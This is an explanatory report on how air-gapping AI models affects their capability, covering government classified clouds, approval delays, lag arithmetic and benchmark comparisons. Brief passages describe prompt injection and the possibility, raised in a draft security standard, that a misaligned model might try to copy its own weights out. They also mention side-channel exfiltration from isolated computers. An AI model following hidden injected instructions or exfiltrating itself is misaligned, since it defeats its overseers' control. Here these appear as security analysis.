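# The capability cost of air-gapping AI systems for security

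## What an air gap is and why AI is put behind one

An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the internet or any other outside network. Data enters or leaves only by controlled transfer, for instance on a disk that somebody has checked and carried by hand. Governments have long kept secrets on isolated computers, and they now run artificial intelligence there too. Security specialists also urge the companies that build AI to isolate their strongest systems, so that foreign states cannot steal them.

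Most people use AI as a connected system, one that users, vendors or tools reach over the internet or over a network joined to it. The vendor can replace the model with a better one overnight, and the model can look things up on the web while it works. An air gap makes model upgrades slow and web searches impossible. The capability cost of the gap is whatever the isolated system does less well, later or more slowly than the best connected system available at the same time.

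### Strict and loose meanings

The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets security rules for US government systems that handle national security information, gives a strict definition of an air gap. The two systems must have no physical connection, and data must move between them "only manually, under human control". A computer in a locked room meets this definition if an operator brings it files on a disk, but not if it receives them through a filtered cable, however good the filter is.

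Even that wording may allow radio links, since they are arguably not physical connections. In October 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website security certificates agree on common rules, discussed how to fix this. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes two candidate wordings from that discussion. One adds "or wirelessly" to the older definition. The other is a new definition that rules out any connection, "electrical, wireless, or any other networking", and requires a person and a transfer device to move data.

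Technology vendors use the term much more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* includes "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, and TechTarget's *air gapping* also includes a logical kind. In a logical gap, software rules keep two systems apart while the hardware that could join them stays in place, so it would not meet the committee's definition. IBM acknowledges that the looser kinds are less secure. They are attractive because software behind them is easier to keep up to date, and the same tradeoff between security and ease of updating applies to AI models.

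In writing about AI, "air-gapped" usually describes a whole network. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in an "air-gapped" cloud that about 10,000 people could in theory use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, calls its proposed network air-gapped even though encrypted links may connect offices and data centers in different cities. In both cases the gap separates the network from outside systems, while machines inside the network exchange data as usual.

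### Classified networks and classified clouds

A classified network is one that a government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet. The main American network for information up to the "secret" level is SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network), which connects military sites and other agencies over encrypted links.

A classified cloud is a vendor's data center attached to such a network. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one, Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart, connects directly to SIPRNet, and is operated by cleared US citizens. Staff on SIPRNet can use its computing power much as a business uses Microsoft's public cloud.

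The "Impact Level" in that title belongs to a scale on which the Defense Department ranks cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. The department's information technology agency, DISA, maintains it. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has four levels:

| Impact Level | Information | How users reach the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
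| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which agencies must safeguard by law or policy | The department's unclassified network; private or internet links for some other customers |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or other approved private circuits |

Only level 6 is air-gapped. The department's unclassified network has gateways to the internet, so an AI tool at level 4 or 5 is a connected system, though a well-guarded one. The guide does not cover information classified above secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, still used the term in May 2026,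 when it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its level 6 and level 7 networks.

DISA requires a level 6 service to run on dedicated machines in a closed environment, separate from the rest of the vendor's cloud. It expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product, but in practice the copy may offer less. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), a list of clouds with defense authorization, shows Amazon's GovCloud at levels 4 and 5 with basic computing infrastructure, platforms for building software, and finished applications. It shows Amazon's Secret Region, at level 6, with infrastructure only. The list covers only approved services, so Amazon may have had others ready that officials had not approved.

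### How a model gets onto an isolated network

Bringing an AI model across an air gap mainly means copying in a very large file. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less hardware, leaves the weights unchanged, and needs no internet connection. A government can therefore leave the training to a company, bring in a copy of the weights, and run the model behind the air gap.

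That copy then does not change. Manson reported that Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 was "static", meaning that it could read files but not learn from them. The weights of a public chatbot are generally also fixed between updates, so the handicap of isolation is the wait for the next copy. The usual measure of this handicap is the lag, the time by which the newest model on an isolated network trails the newest public one.

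An agency can install an open-weight model on an isolated network without the developer's help, because anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines. With any other model, the company must agree to install its weights on the network, and it then has one more copy to guard. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department had signed up providers of both kinds of model for its classified networks and described the open-source part as a new effort.

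Weights, software patches and documents can enter an air-gapped network in several ways. The simplest is checked media, where staff scan a disk for malicious code and carry it in. A one-way link is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, so files can come in but nothing can leave by the same route. A cross-domain solution is approved equipment that passes checked data between networks of different security levels, in some designs both ways. Links and cross-domain equipment that work automatically break the air gap in the committee's strict sense, but networks that people call air-gapped may well use them. The US standards agency NIST, in text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, notes that the more advanced filters are generally unavailable off the shelf.

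A system also needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before it may run on a US government network. An ATO is the formal decision that the system is secure enough for that network, and the official who signs it accepts whatever risk remains. For commercial cloud services, DISA splits the decision in two. It first assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization. At level 4 and above, some part of the department must sponsor the service for this step. The office that wants to use the service then has its own official weigh the risk to its information and grant the ATO. The provisional authorization covers one service, not the company as a whole. A finished application, including an AI application, needs its own provisional authorization even if it runs on a cloud that already has one.

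Most of this procedure also applies at levels 4 and 5. A connected AI tool for unclassified military work also needs a sponsor, an assessment and signed approval. So when a model reaches a classified network a year late, the air gap may account for only part of the delay.

### Whose secrets the gap protects

Governments isolate AI to protect the data they give it. An intelligence analyst who pastes a secret report into a public chatbot sends it to a company's servers. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for isolation on these grounds in *Securing Intelligence*, written for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They point out that a cloud provider sees everything its clients ask, and they cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT and laws that restrict where data may go.

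Other items on the list are weaker reasons for an air gap. Hidden biases in commercial models are in the weights, so isolating the model doesn't remove them. An air gap gives only partial protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Isolation limits where hostile text can come from and where stolen data can go, but the model is just as likely to follow the hidden instructions.

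AI companies would isolate their systems for a different reason, to protect the weights and the research behind them from theft. Thiergart and colleagues' draft is written for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level in a 2024 scale by the research organization RAND for protecting model weights. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the weights of the strongest models, along with any research and software that would help a rival build something comparable. They also want to protect the models' inputs, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. They raise the possibility that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers', might try to copy itself out, but they leave specific defenses against that for later versions of the draft.

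An air gap hampers different people depending on which of these purposes it serves. When a government isolates AI, its analysts and soldiers use a finished model behind the gap. They may have to work with an older model, fewer tools and less computing power, while the company outside continues its research at full speed. When a company isolates its own work, it develops the model behind the gap. Its researchers have to bring all outside code and data through a checkpoint, which would probably slow their progress, perhaps below a rival's pace. Customers would notice only later, when models arrive late or the company decides not to offer some of them over the internet.

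Isolating a model to protect its users' data and isolating it to protect its weights are not interchangeable. Running a model on a classified network keeps an analyst's questions from leaking to the internet. But if the company also sells that model to the public, the same weights sit on its connected servers, where a thief can still try to steal them.

### What an air gap stops

An air gap stops attacks that need a network path from outside, including ordinary remote hacking. It does much less to stop attacks through people and objects that have a legitimate reason to cross it. Thiergart and colleagues list six routes of attack on an AI company: insiders, compromised supplies, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side channels and hostile inputs to the models. An air gap directly addresses network exploitation. The others require guards, vetting, hardware inspection and data screening,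 which have costs of their own.

The best-known failure is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked uranium enrichment in Iran. The centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it, were controlled by small industrial computers that an outside attacker could not reach over a network. Deaile's *Air Gapping* recounts that the program came in on a USB drive. It spread through infected USB devices, according to the security company OPSWAT, and its designers built it to alter how the industrial computers worked without any network access.

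Updates to an isolated AI system enter by the same route as an attack. Each new model or patch is a large file from outside that could carry something harmful. An agency that checks every update thoroughly will run older software, but one that rushes the checks risks an attack like Stuxnet, which hit Iran's operators. Stuxnet is weaker evidence that theft can succeed across an air gap, because it only had to get in and break something. A thief also has to get the model's weights out, and those of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

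Side channels, which are signals a machine gives off by accident, such as radio emissions or changes in its power use, bear on that difference. OPSWAT notes that researchers have also moved data out of isolated computers with blinking lights and ultrasound. Deaile describes how the American emission standards known as TEMPEST use minimum distances and metal enclosures to block radio signals. Side channels tend to be slow, so a password or a short message could leak through one far more easily than a set of weights. In this respect, an air gap protects an AI company's weights better than a government's secrets.

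### What a fair measure compares

A fair measure of the capability cost compares the same user doing the same task on the same date, changing only whether the system is isolated. The date matters because models improve so fast that an isolated model from 2024 will look poor beside a public one from 2026, which is little evidence about the effect of isolation unless the gap kept the older model in place. The task matters because translating a document already on the network doesn't require the internet, while answering a question about this morning's news does. The user matters because a practiced analyst may get more out of a weak model than a novice gets out of a strong one.

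A test comparing air-gapped and connected AI has to use unclassified documents similar to the secret ones, because analysts are not allowed to put secret documents into a public chatbot. For a military user, the best available comparison is often a connected tool at level 5. It went through much the same approvals as the air-gapped tool, so the remaining difference is closer to the effect of the gap. An AI company could run a similar test by doing the same research project twice, once on an isolated network and once on a connected one, with the same staff and number of chips. The extra weeks needed on the isolated network would measure the effect of the gap.

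## How isolation makes an AI system older and weaker

Isolation weakens an AI system because the model reaches its users late and, once running, cannot use many things that a connected model can. The delay comes from several steps between a model's public release and its first use on an isolated network. Some of those steps would delay a connected government tool just as long.

### From public release to first use

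An agency that wants to run a new model on a classified network needs a contract, as it would for a connected tool. If the developer keeps the weights private, the agency may also have to vet two companies. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that defense customers might need to certify the model's developer separately from the vendor whose application uses it. With an open-weight model in a sealed environment, they might not have to certify the developer. Isolation might then reduce the paperwork, though the agency would usually start with a weaker model.

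Contracts can also fail for reasons unrelated to networks. The Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the limits Anthropic set on their use. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the department labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, called the migration "fast-tracked". Analysts on those networks lose access to later versions of Claude, no matter how quickly files can be transferred onto the networks.

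The security review comes next, and it can take months even without an air gap. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers AI tools for unclassified work. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Elon Musk's Grok joined the portal the same day, an addition that Vincent (2026) described as long anticipated in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

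In the commercial cloud, changing to a new model only requires editing a setting, as the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) explains. Behind an air gap, each new version needs a digitally signed package, another security review and a log of everyone who handled it.

Moving the weights across the air gap also adds a delay, but a short one. The blog gives their size as 10 to 400 gigabytes. A one-way link running at one gigabit per second would transfer 400 gigabytes in under an hour. Even a model ten times larger would take about nine hours, so a delay of months must have other causes.

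Installation can take much longer if the new model needs more memory than the local chips have. A public cloud customer can rent more chips, but an isolated site has to buy and install them or shrink the model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Precision Federal's *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026), a contractor's guide, says that teams choose the model, hardware and software once and then have to keep them for months. If the machines are already suitable, installation is easy. A source close to Palantir, the defense software company that hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was "simple".

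The system then needs an authorization to operate (ATO). The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* confirms that NIPRGPT, the Air Force's chatbot for unclassified work, needed one too. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". An agency that wants the same tool on a connected and an isolated network may have to go through the process twice, and only the second round is due to isolation.

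Last, people need accounts, training and a connection between the model and the software they already use. Kahn describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing military programs, so engineers have to redo each connection when the model changes. This is true on any network, but on a classified one the engineers also need security clearances, which makes them scarcer. That delay comes from secrecy rules and would remain even if the network were connected to the outside.

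### What an installed model still lacks

A model's weights hold no information from after its training, and an isolated model can't search the web, so it can look up newer facts only on its own network. Many tools do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. Staff can import news and reference works every day, so isolation matters most for questions about the last few hours or about subjects nobody thought to import. Some connected government tools have similar limits. NIPRGPT, for example, has retrieval, but the Department of the Air Force says it has no access to any network outside its authorized boundaries.

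Air-gapping limits agents more than chatbots. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and using other services as it goes. A coding agent on the internet downloads software packages when it needs them. The software vendor TrueFoundry says that on an air-gapped system, code, data and packages come in only on signed physical media. The agency can keep local copies of common packages, but an agent that needs a missing package, a mapping service or another company's model has to wait for a person to bring it in. This may have mattered little so far, because the Pentagon, according to Kahn, used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent.

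An isolated site also has a fixed number of chips. A public cloud can shift computing power to whichever customers are busy, an ability Precision Federal lists among those an air-gapped system loses. Shortages are likely to be worst in a crisis, when everyone has questions at once. They can make answers worse as well as slower, since many current models give better answers when they have more computing time to reason.

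The vendor can't repair an isolated model remotely. If it discovers that a certain kind of prompt makes the model leak data or write faulty code, it can fix its public service within hours, but the isolated copy keeps the flaw until the fix is reviewed and transferred.

Air-gapping also keeps the developer from learning how the model performs. Companies use records of errors and complaints to decide what to improve, and no such records leave an air-gapped network automatically. Over several generations, models may get better at what the public asks for but stay mediocre at what intelligence analysts need. An agency could write a report on the failures, remove the secrets and send it out by hand. Many customers of connected systems also forbid vendors to use their data, so the air gap accounts for only part of the lost feedback.

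### What a model gains behind the gap

If the answer to a question is in classified files, an old model that can read them is more useful than the best public model, which may never lawfully receive them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) give a wartime example in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. In Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command used Claude on a classified network through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform. An analyst with a newer chatbot on an unclassified laptop could not have done the same work. Isolation has a capability cost only on tasks that both isolated and connected systems could do, so nobody can calculate one for a task like this.

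Viggh and Tsagaratos add that a model on the agency's own machines keeps running when the internet fails or the vendor has an outage. The model also stays the same until somebody replaces it, which has some value to people who depend on it. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and Scientific American reports that military users had learned Claude's by trial and error. Kahn worries that after a switch, people will watch for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

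### The average lag

How far an isolated network lags behind public models depends on two numbers. D is the number of days a model takes to get from public release to its first user on the network, and U is the number of days between imports. We assume that public models improve steadily and that each import starts with the newest model then available.

A model is D days behind the public frontier when it arrives. As public models improve, the lag grows by one day each day until it reaches D + U. A replacement then brings it back to D, and the cycle repeats every U days. The average lag is therefore D + U/2 days.

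If D is 30 and U is 0, each new model enters as soon as it has cleared a 30-day process, and the lag is always 30 days. The Pentagon's target for new models is also 30 days. If D stays at 30 but imports happen every 90 days, the lag runs from 30 to 120 days and averages 75. The schedule then adds an average of 45 days to the lag, compared with 30 from the process.

If D is 425 days and U is 180, the lag runs from 425 to 605 days and averages 515, or about 17 months. GPT-4 took close to 425 days to reach Microsoft's isolated cloud. This case assumes that the agency can process several models at once, since a new import starts every 180 days and each takes 425. If the agency could process only one model at a time, U would also be at least 425, and the average lag would rise to about 638 days.

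Cutting a day from the approval time D lowers the average lag by a full day, while cutting a day from the interval between imports U lowers it by only half a day. More frequent imports also require more reviews and make users relearn the system more often. An agency with a slow approval process would therefore usually do better to speed it up than to run it more often.

The formula gives the total lag behind the public frontier, including delays that a connected government tool would also have. The lag due to isolation is that total minus the connected tool's lag. For example, if a tool on the Pentagon's unclassified network takes 90 days to approve and gets a new model every 90 days, its average lag is 135 days. If the isolated tool's lag is 515 days, isolation accounts for 380 of those days, or somewhat fewer if secrecy rules such as clearances caused part of the wait.

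### What a lag does to capability

A lag matters more when AI improves faster. If a measure of ability doubles every d months, a model L months behind scores lower by a factor of 2^(L/d). An isolated model scores half as high as a current one if it is one doubling time behind, and a quarter as high if it is two behind.

A widely used measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent running the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

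In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

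The table applies a doubling time of four months to the three cases. The last column shows the horizon of an isolated agent when the best public agent has a horizon of 16 hours.

| D (days) | U (days) | Average lag | Horizon divided by | Isolated agent's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 days | 1.2 | 13.5 hours |
| 30 | 90 | 75 days | 1.5 | 10.4 hours |
| 425 | 180 | 515 days | 19 | 51 minutes |

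An agency that imports new models quickly keeps most of the public agent's time horizon. If it imports slowly, its agent's horizon is so much shorter that the agent suits a different class of work. The public agent's horizon is then about 11 times as long just after an import and 31 times as long just before the next.

These figures depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change hardly affects the 75-day case, but the factor for the 515-day case could then be anywhere from 14 to 26. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that shifts all models equally cancels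 out in the ratio of two horizons, so the comparison between isolated and public agents is more reliable than either horizon alone. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

Progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this on a general index of capability, not on time horizons, so it doesn't show that the four-month doubling time has halved. But if a doubling time did halve, an approval process that took as long as before would put a system twice as many doublings behind, and a lag that used to cut its ability to a half would cut it to a quarter.

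People who work alongside a model probably lose less than the table suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a script for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 users matched the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the same progress took about 1.8 times as long with the older model. That slowdown matters, but a skilled person evidently still gets a good deal done with an older model. The pilot covered a single task of a kind at which AI is especially strong, so an analyst who mainly reads and writes reports might lose less.

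### The Remote Labor Index

A test based on paid work shows how much one year of lag can matter. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and its score is the percentage of projects on which trained evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

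An agency thirteen months behind would have an agent that completes one project in forty, while the best public agent completes two in five. With an average lag of 515 days, the agency's model in November 2026 would date from June 2025, before the index existed. The doubling formula fits this index poorly because a percentage can't double forever. As public models approach 100%, an isolated model a year behind will catch up on these projects, and the capability gap will shift to harder work.

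The choice of vendor also matters. In Anthropic's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so an agency that could not buy from Anthropic would have lost about half the score even with no lag. The Pentagon, which was removing Claude, had put itself in that position through a contract dispute.

The loss on simple tasks is smaller than this gap suggests. Mazeika and colleagues cite research that found models near human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administrative work, at a time when the best agent was failing more than 97% of their freelance projects. Either generation of model may summarize a ten-page report well. By METR's curves, agents with horizons of ten and sixteen hours should both nearly always succeed at a ten-minute task. Scientific American describes Claude's main military job as summarizing information, so a moderate lag may have made little difference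 to that use.

Newer models also seem to have improved less at judgment than at tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much intelligence analysis depends on judgment, so an analyst using last year's model may be missing less than you would expect from coding scores.

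The benchmark gap may understate the capability loss for agents, because their errors accumulate over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish only about 36% of the time, so a four-point gap per step becomes a 46-point gap over the whole task.

Benchmarks also compare old and new models when both are well equipped. Before scoring a model, METR chooses software that gives it tools and manages its work, and fixes failures caused by the setup. An agent behind an air gap may have an older model and also lack a package or service that one of the 20 steps requires. The whole task then fails, however good the model is. Even if nothing is missing, people may not delegate work to an agent that succeeds one time in forty, because checking the results would take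 longer than doing the job themselves.

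## Tests of models without the internet, outside tools or large computers

No public study seems to have compared the same classified work on an isolated and a connected system. Researchers and AI companies have measured the losses from isolation one at a time, using unclassified tasks. They run one model with and without web search, or they compare open-weight models with closed ones, which stay on their makers' servers. A real isolated site, however, may suffer several of these losses at once.

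### Losing web search and tools

The clearest comparison of models with and without tools uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, drawn from dozens of subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives each model two scores, one from a run in which it could only reason and one from a run in which it could also search the web, open pages and run code. R&D World (2026) collected similar pairs of scores for slightly older models from the companies' own documents.

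| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

Removing the tools lowered scores by between 4 and 11 points. The strongest model lost the least, perhaps because it already knew more of what a search would have found. If this pattern holds generally, a site with an old model starts from a lower score and also loses more without tools. The GPT-5.5 row is harder to compare with the others because OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests.

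An air-gapped site can still let the model run code on local machines, so in that respect it would lose less than the table suggests. It could lose more in another respect, because much ordinary work involves questions that a search answers in seconds, such as who now holds a certain office. The exam's questions were chosen so that a quick web search would not answer them, and Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam.

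BrowseComp is at the opposite extreme because it tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. R&D World's table lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% working alone and 93.3% when several agents shared the work. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, without some of Fable's safeguards against misuse. An isolated model would probably lose most of that score.

A model without search may also give a wrong answer when it should say it doesn't know. In a knowledge test by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Users of an isolated system can't check a doubtful answer on the web, so they have to check it against local files or ask a colleague.

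Some of the most valuable tools don't need the internet. Chartography is a test of 100 tasks in reading specialized charts, such as contour maps and survival curves. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the images alone and 86.2% when Anthropic gave it a cropping tool and a small computing environment with standard software libraries. Older models gained even more. Opus 5, for example, went from 29.6% to 83.0%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports a similar jump on a test of 100 questions about real PDF documents. Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them unaided, 72.7% with Anthropic's internal software for managing the model's work, and 87.6% with Python tools.

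An isolated site can install all of these tools. If it gives its analysts only a chat window, the model could score 40 or 50 points lower on charts and documents, a drop several times larger than Fable 5.1's on the exam when it had no tools. That drop would be due to poor installation, and a connected government chatbot without the tools would have it too.

Tools help little on some problems. On 49 recent research-level mathematics problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of just over one problem. The training data may have included some of the papers the problems came from, which would raise both scores and could hide some of the value of tools.

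Agents can also do a great deal of programming offline. ProgramBench gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, and the agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way, without the internet or tools that decompile the original. The programs range from small text utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. On the 166 tasks that Anthropic judged reliable, Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. Anthropic did not run the test with internet access for comparison, so the result does not measure how much capability is lost offline. It suggests that an agent with a good model and complete documentation can write large programs behind an air gap. Projects that depend on outside packages are probably harder, since ProgramBench supplies what the agent needs at the start.

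### Old models compared with missing tools

An isolated site might still run Opus 4.8, which was public by June 2026. Without tools, that model scores 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 15.2 points below what a connected user gets from Fable 5.1 with tools. If the site could make only one change, switching to Fable 5.1 without tools would recover 11.1 of those points, while adding tools to Opus 4.8 would recover 8.1.

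How far an older model lags behind a newer one varies a good deal with the work. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks that scientists took from their own research, and the agent does each one in a self-contained computing environment. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, while Fable 5, which is twelve weeks older, scored 24.7%. The two models were only 3.1 points apart on the exam without tools. An analyst who asks difficult factual questions might hardly notice a twelve-week lag, but a laboratory that gives whole research tasks to agents could complete only half as many.

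### Open-weight models and closed ones

An agency without a vendor agreement can run only open-weight models behind its air gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as high.

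On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A US agency that refuses to run Chinese models would therefore be about six months behind instead of three, even if it installed models the day they were released.

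Approval time adds to this lag. Kimi's weights became public on November 4, when the model was 64 days behind. An agency that needed 30 days to approve the model would have started using it on December 4, when it was 94 days behind.

Other estimates are close to Raschka's. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index, built from many benchmarks by their research group, Epoch AI. They found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in their October 2025 analysis. The gap was 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month lag, from Mozilla's comparison of Chinese open models with American ones.

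The gap in points looks larger on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, which it revises as old tests become too easy. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, so the open model's score is roughly a sixth lower than the leader's.

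The lag also changes quickly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimates it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months at its smallest, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, a month after V3. A single release can take an agency that depends on open models from far behind to nearly current, but the agency has no control over when the next one comes.

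These estimates may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, 9 with public questions and 8 with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers tune their models toward public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. Classified work resembles a private benchmark because no developer has seen the questions. If the same difference applies there, an agency that expects its open model to be four months behind could have one that is eight months behind.

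A high index score also doesn't guarantee good results at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. An agency would have to try an open model on its own work to learn how much an 8-point gap on the index affects the results.

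### A test on cyber threat intelligence

In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) tested one open model and two closed models on work that government analysts also do. After a cyberattack, an analyst searches the records for traces of the attacker, removes whatever would identify the victim, and sends the rest to other organizations so they can defend themselves. The open model was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the closed models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

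Real evidence of this kind rarely becomes public, so the researchers made their own. They ran 49 samples of malicious software in an instrumented test environment and replayed five real attacks on a small network they had built. Two analysts independently worked out the right answers and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers used a few cases to adjust their prompts and kept 45 software reports and four attacks for the final test. Each model processed every case three times, and an answer counted only if it appeared in at least two runs.

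| Measure | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of attack found, out of 1,472 | 461 | 363 | 365 |
| Precision: share of reported signs that were real | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Matching behavior to known attack techniques (F1) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Victim's details found, out of 92, with privacy first | 89 | 91 | 92 |
| Wrong links between findings in the final file | 35 | 29 | 14 |
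| Cost of all the final tests at list prices | $75 | $84 | $207 |

F1 combines precision with the share of correct answers the model found, and 1 is a perfect score. The open model was as good as the closed ones at matching techniques. It reported fewer false techniques than either, but missed more real ones.

GLM's main weakness was in identifying signs of attack, such as files or network addresses that belong to the attacker. It reported 912 signs, of which 461 were real, while Opus reported 470, of which 365 were real. Other organizations often load lists of these signs straight into software that blocks everything on them, so each false sign could block something harmless in many places. An analyst can prevent this by checking the list first, but GLM's list is nearly twice as long. An agency that worries most about missing an attack might still prefer GLM if it has enough analysts.

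Vasan and colleagues conclude that GLM matched the closed models at removing the victim's details. It did well with names and addresses, but was weaker on ten phrases the researchers had planted that revealed the victim's industry, size or region. It removed seven of them when told to put privacy first, while both closed models removed all ten. For a secret agency, those phrases could matter more than a missed email address, because together they may reveal who was attacked.

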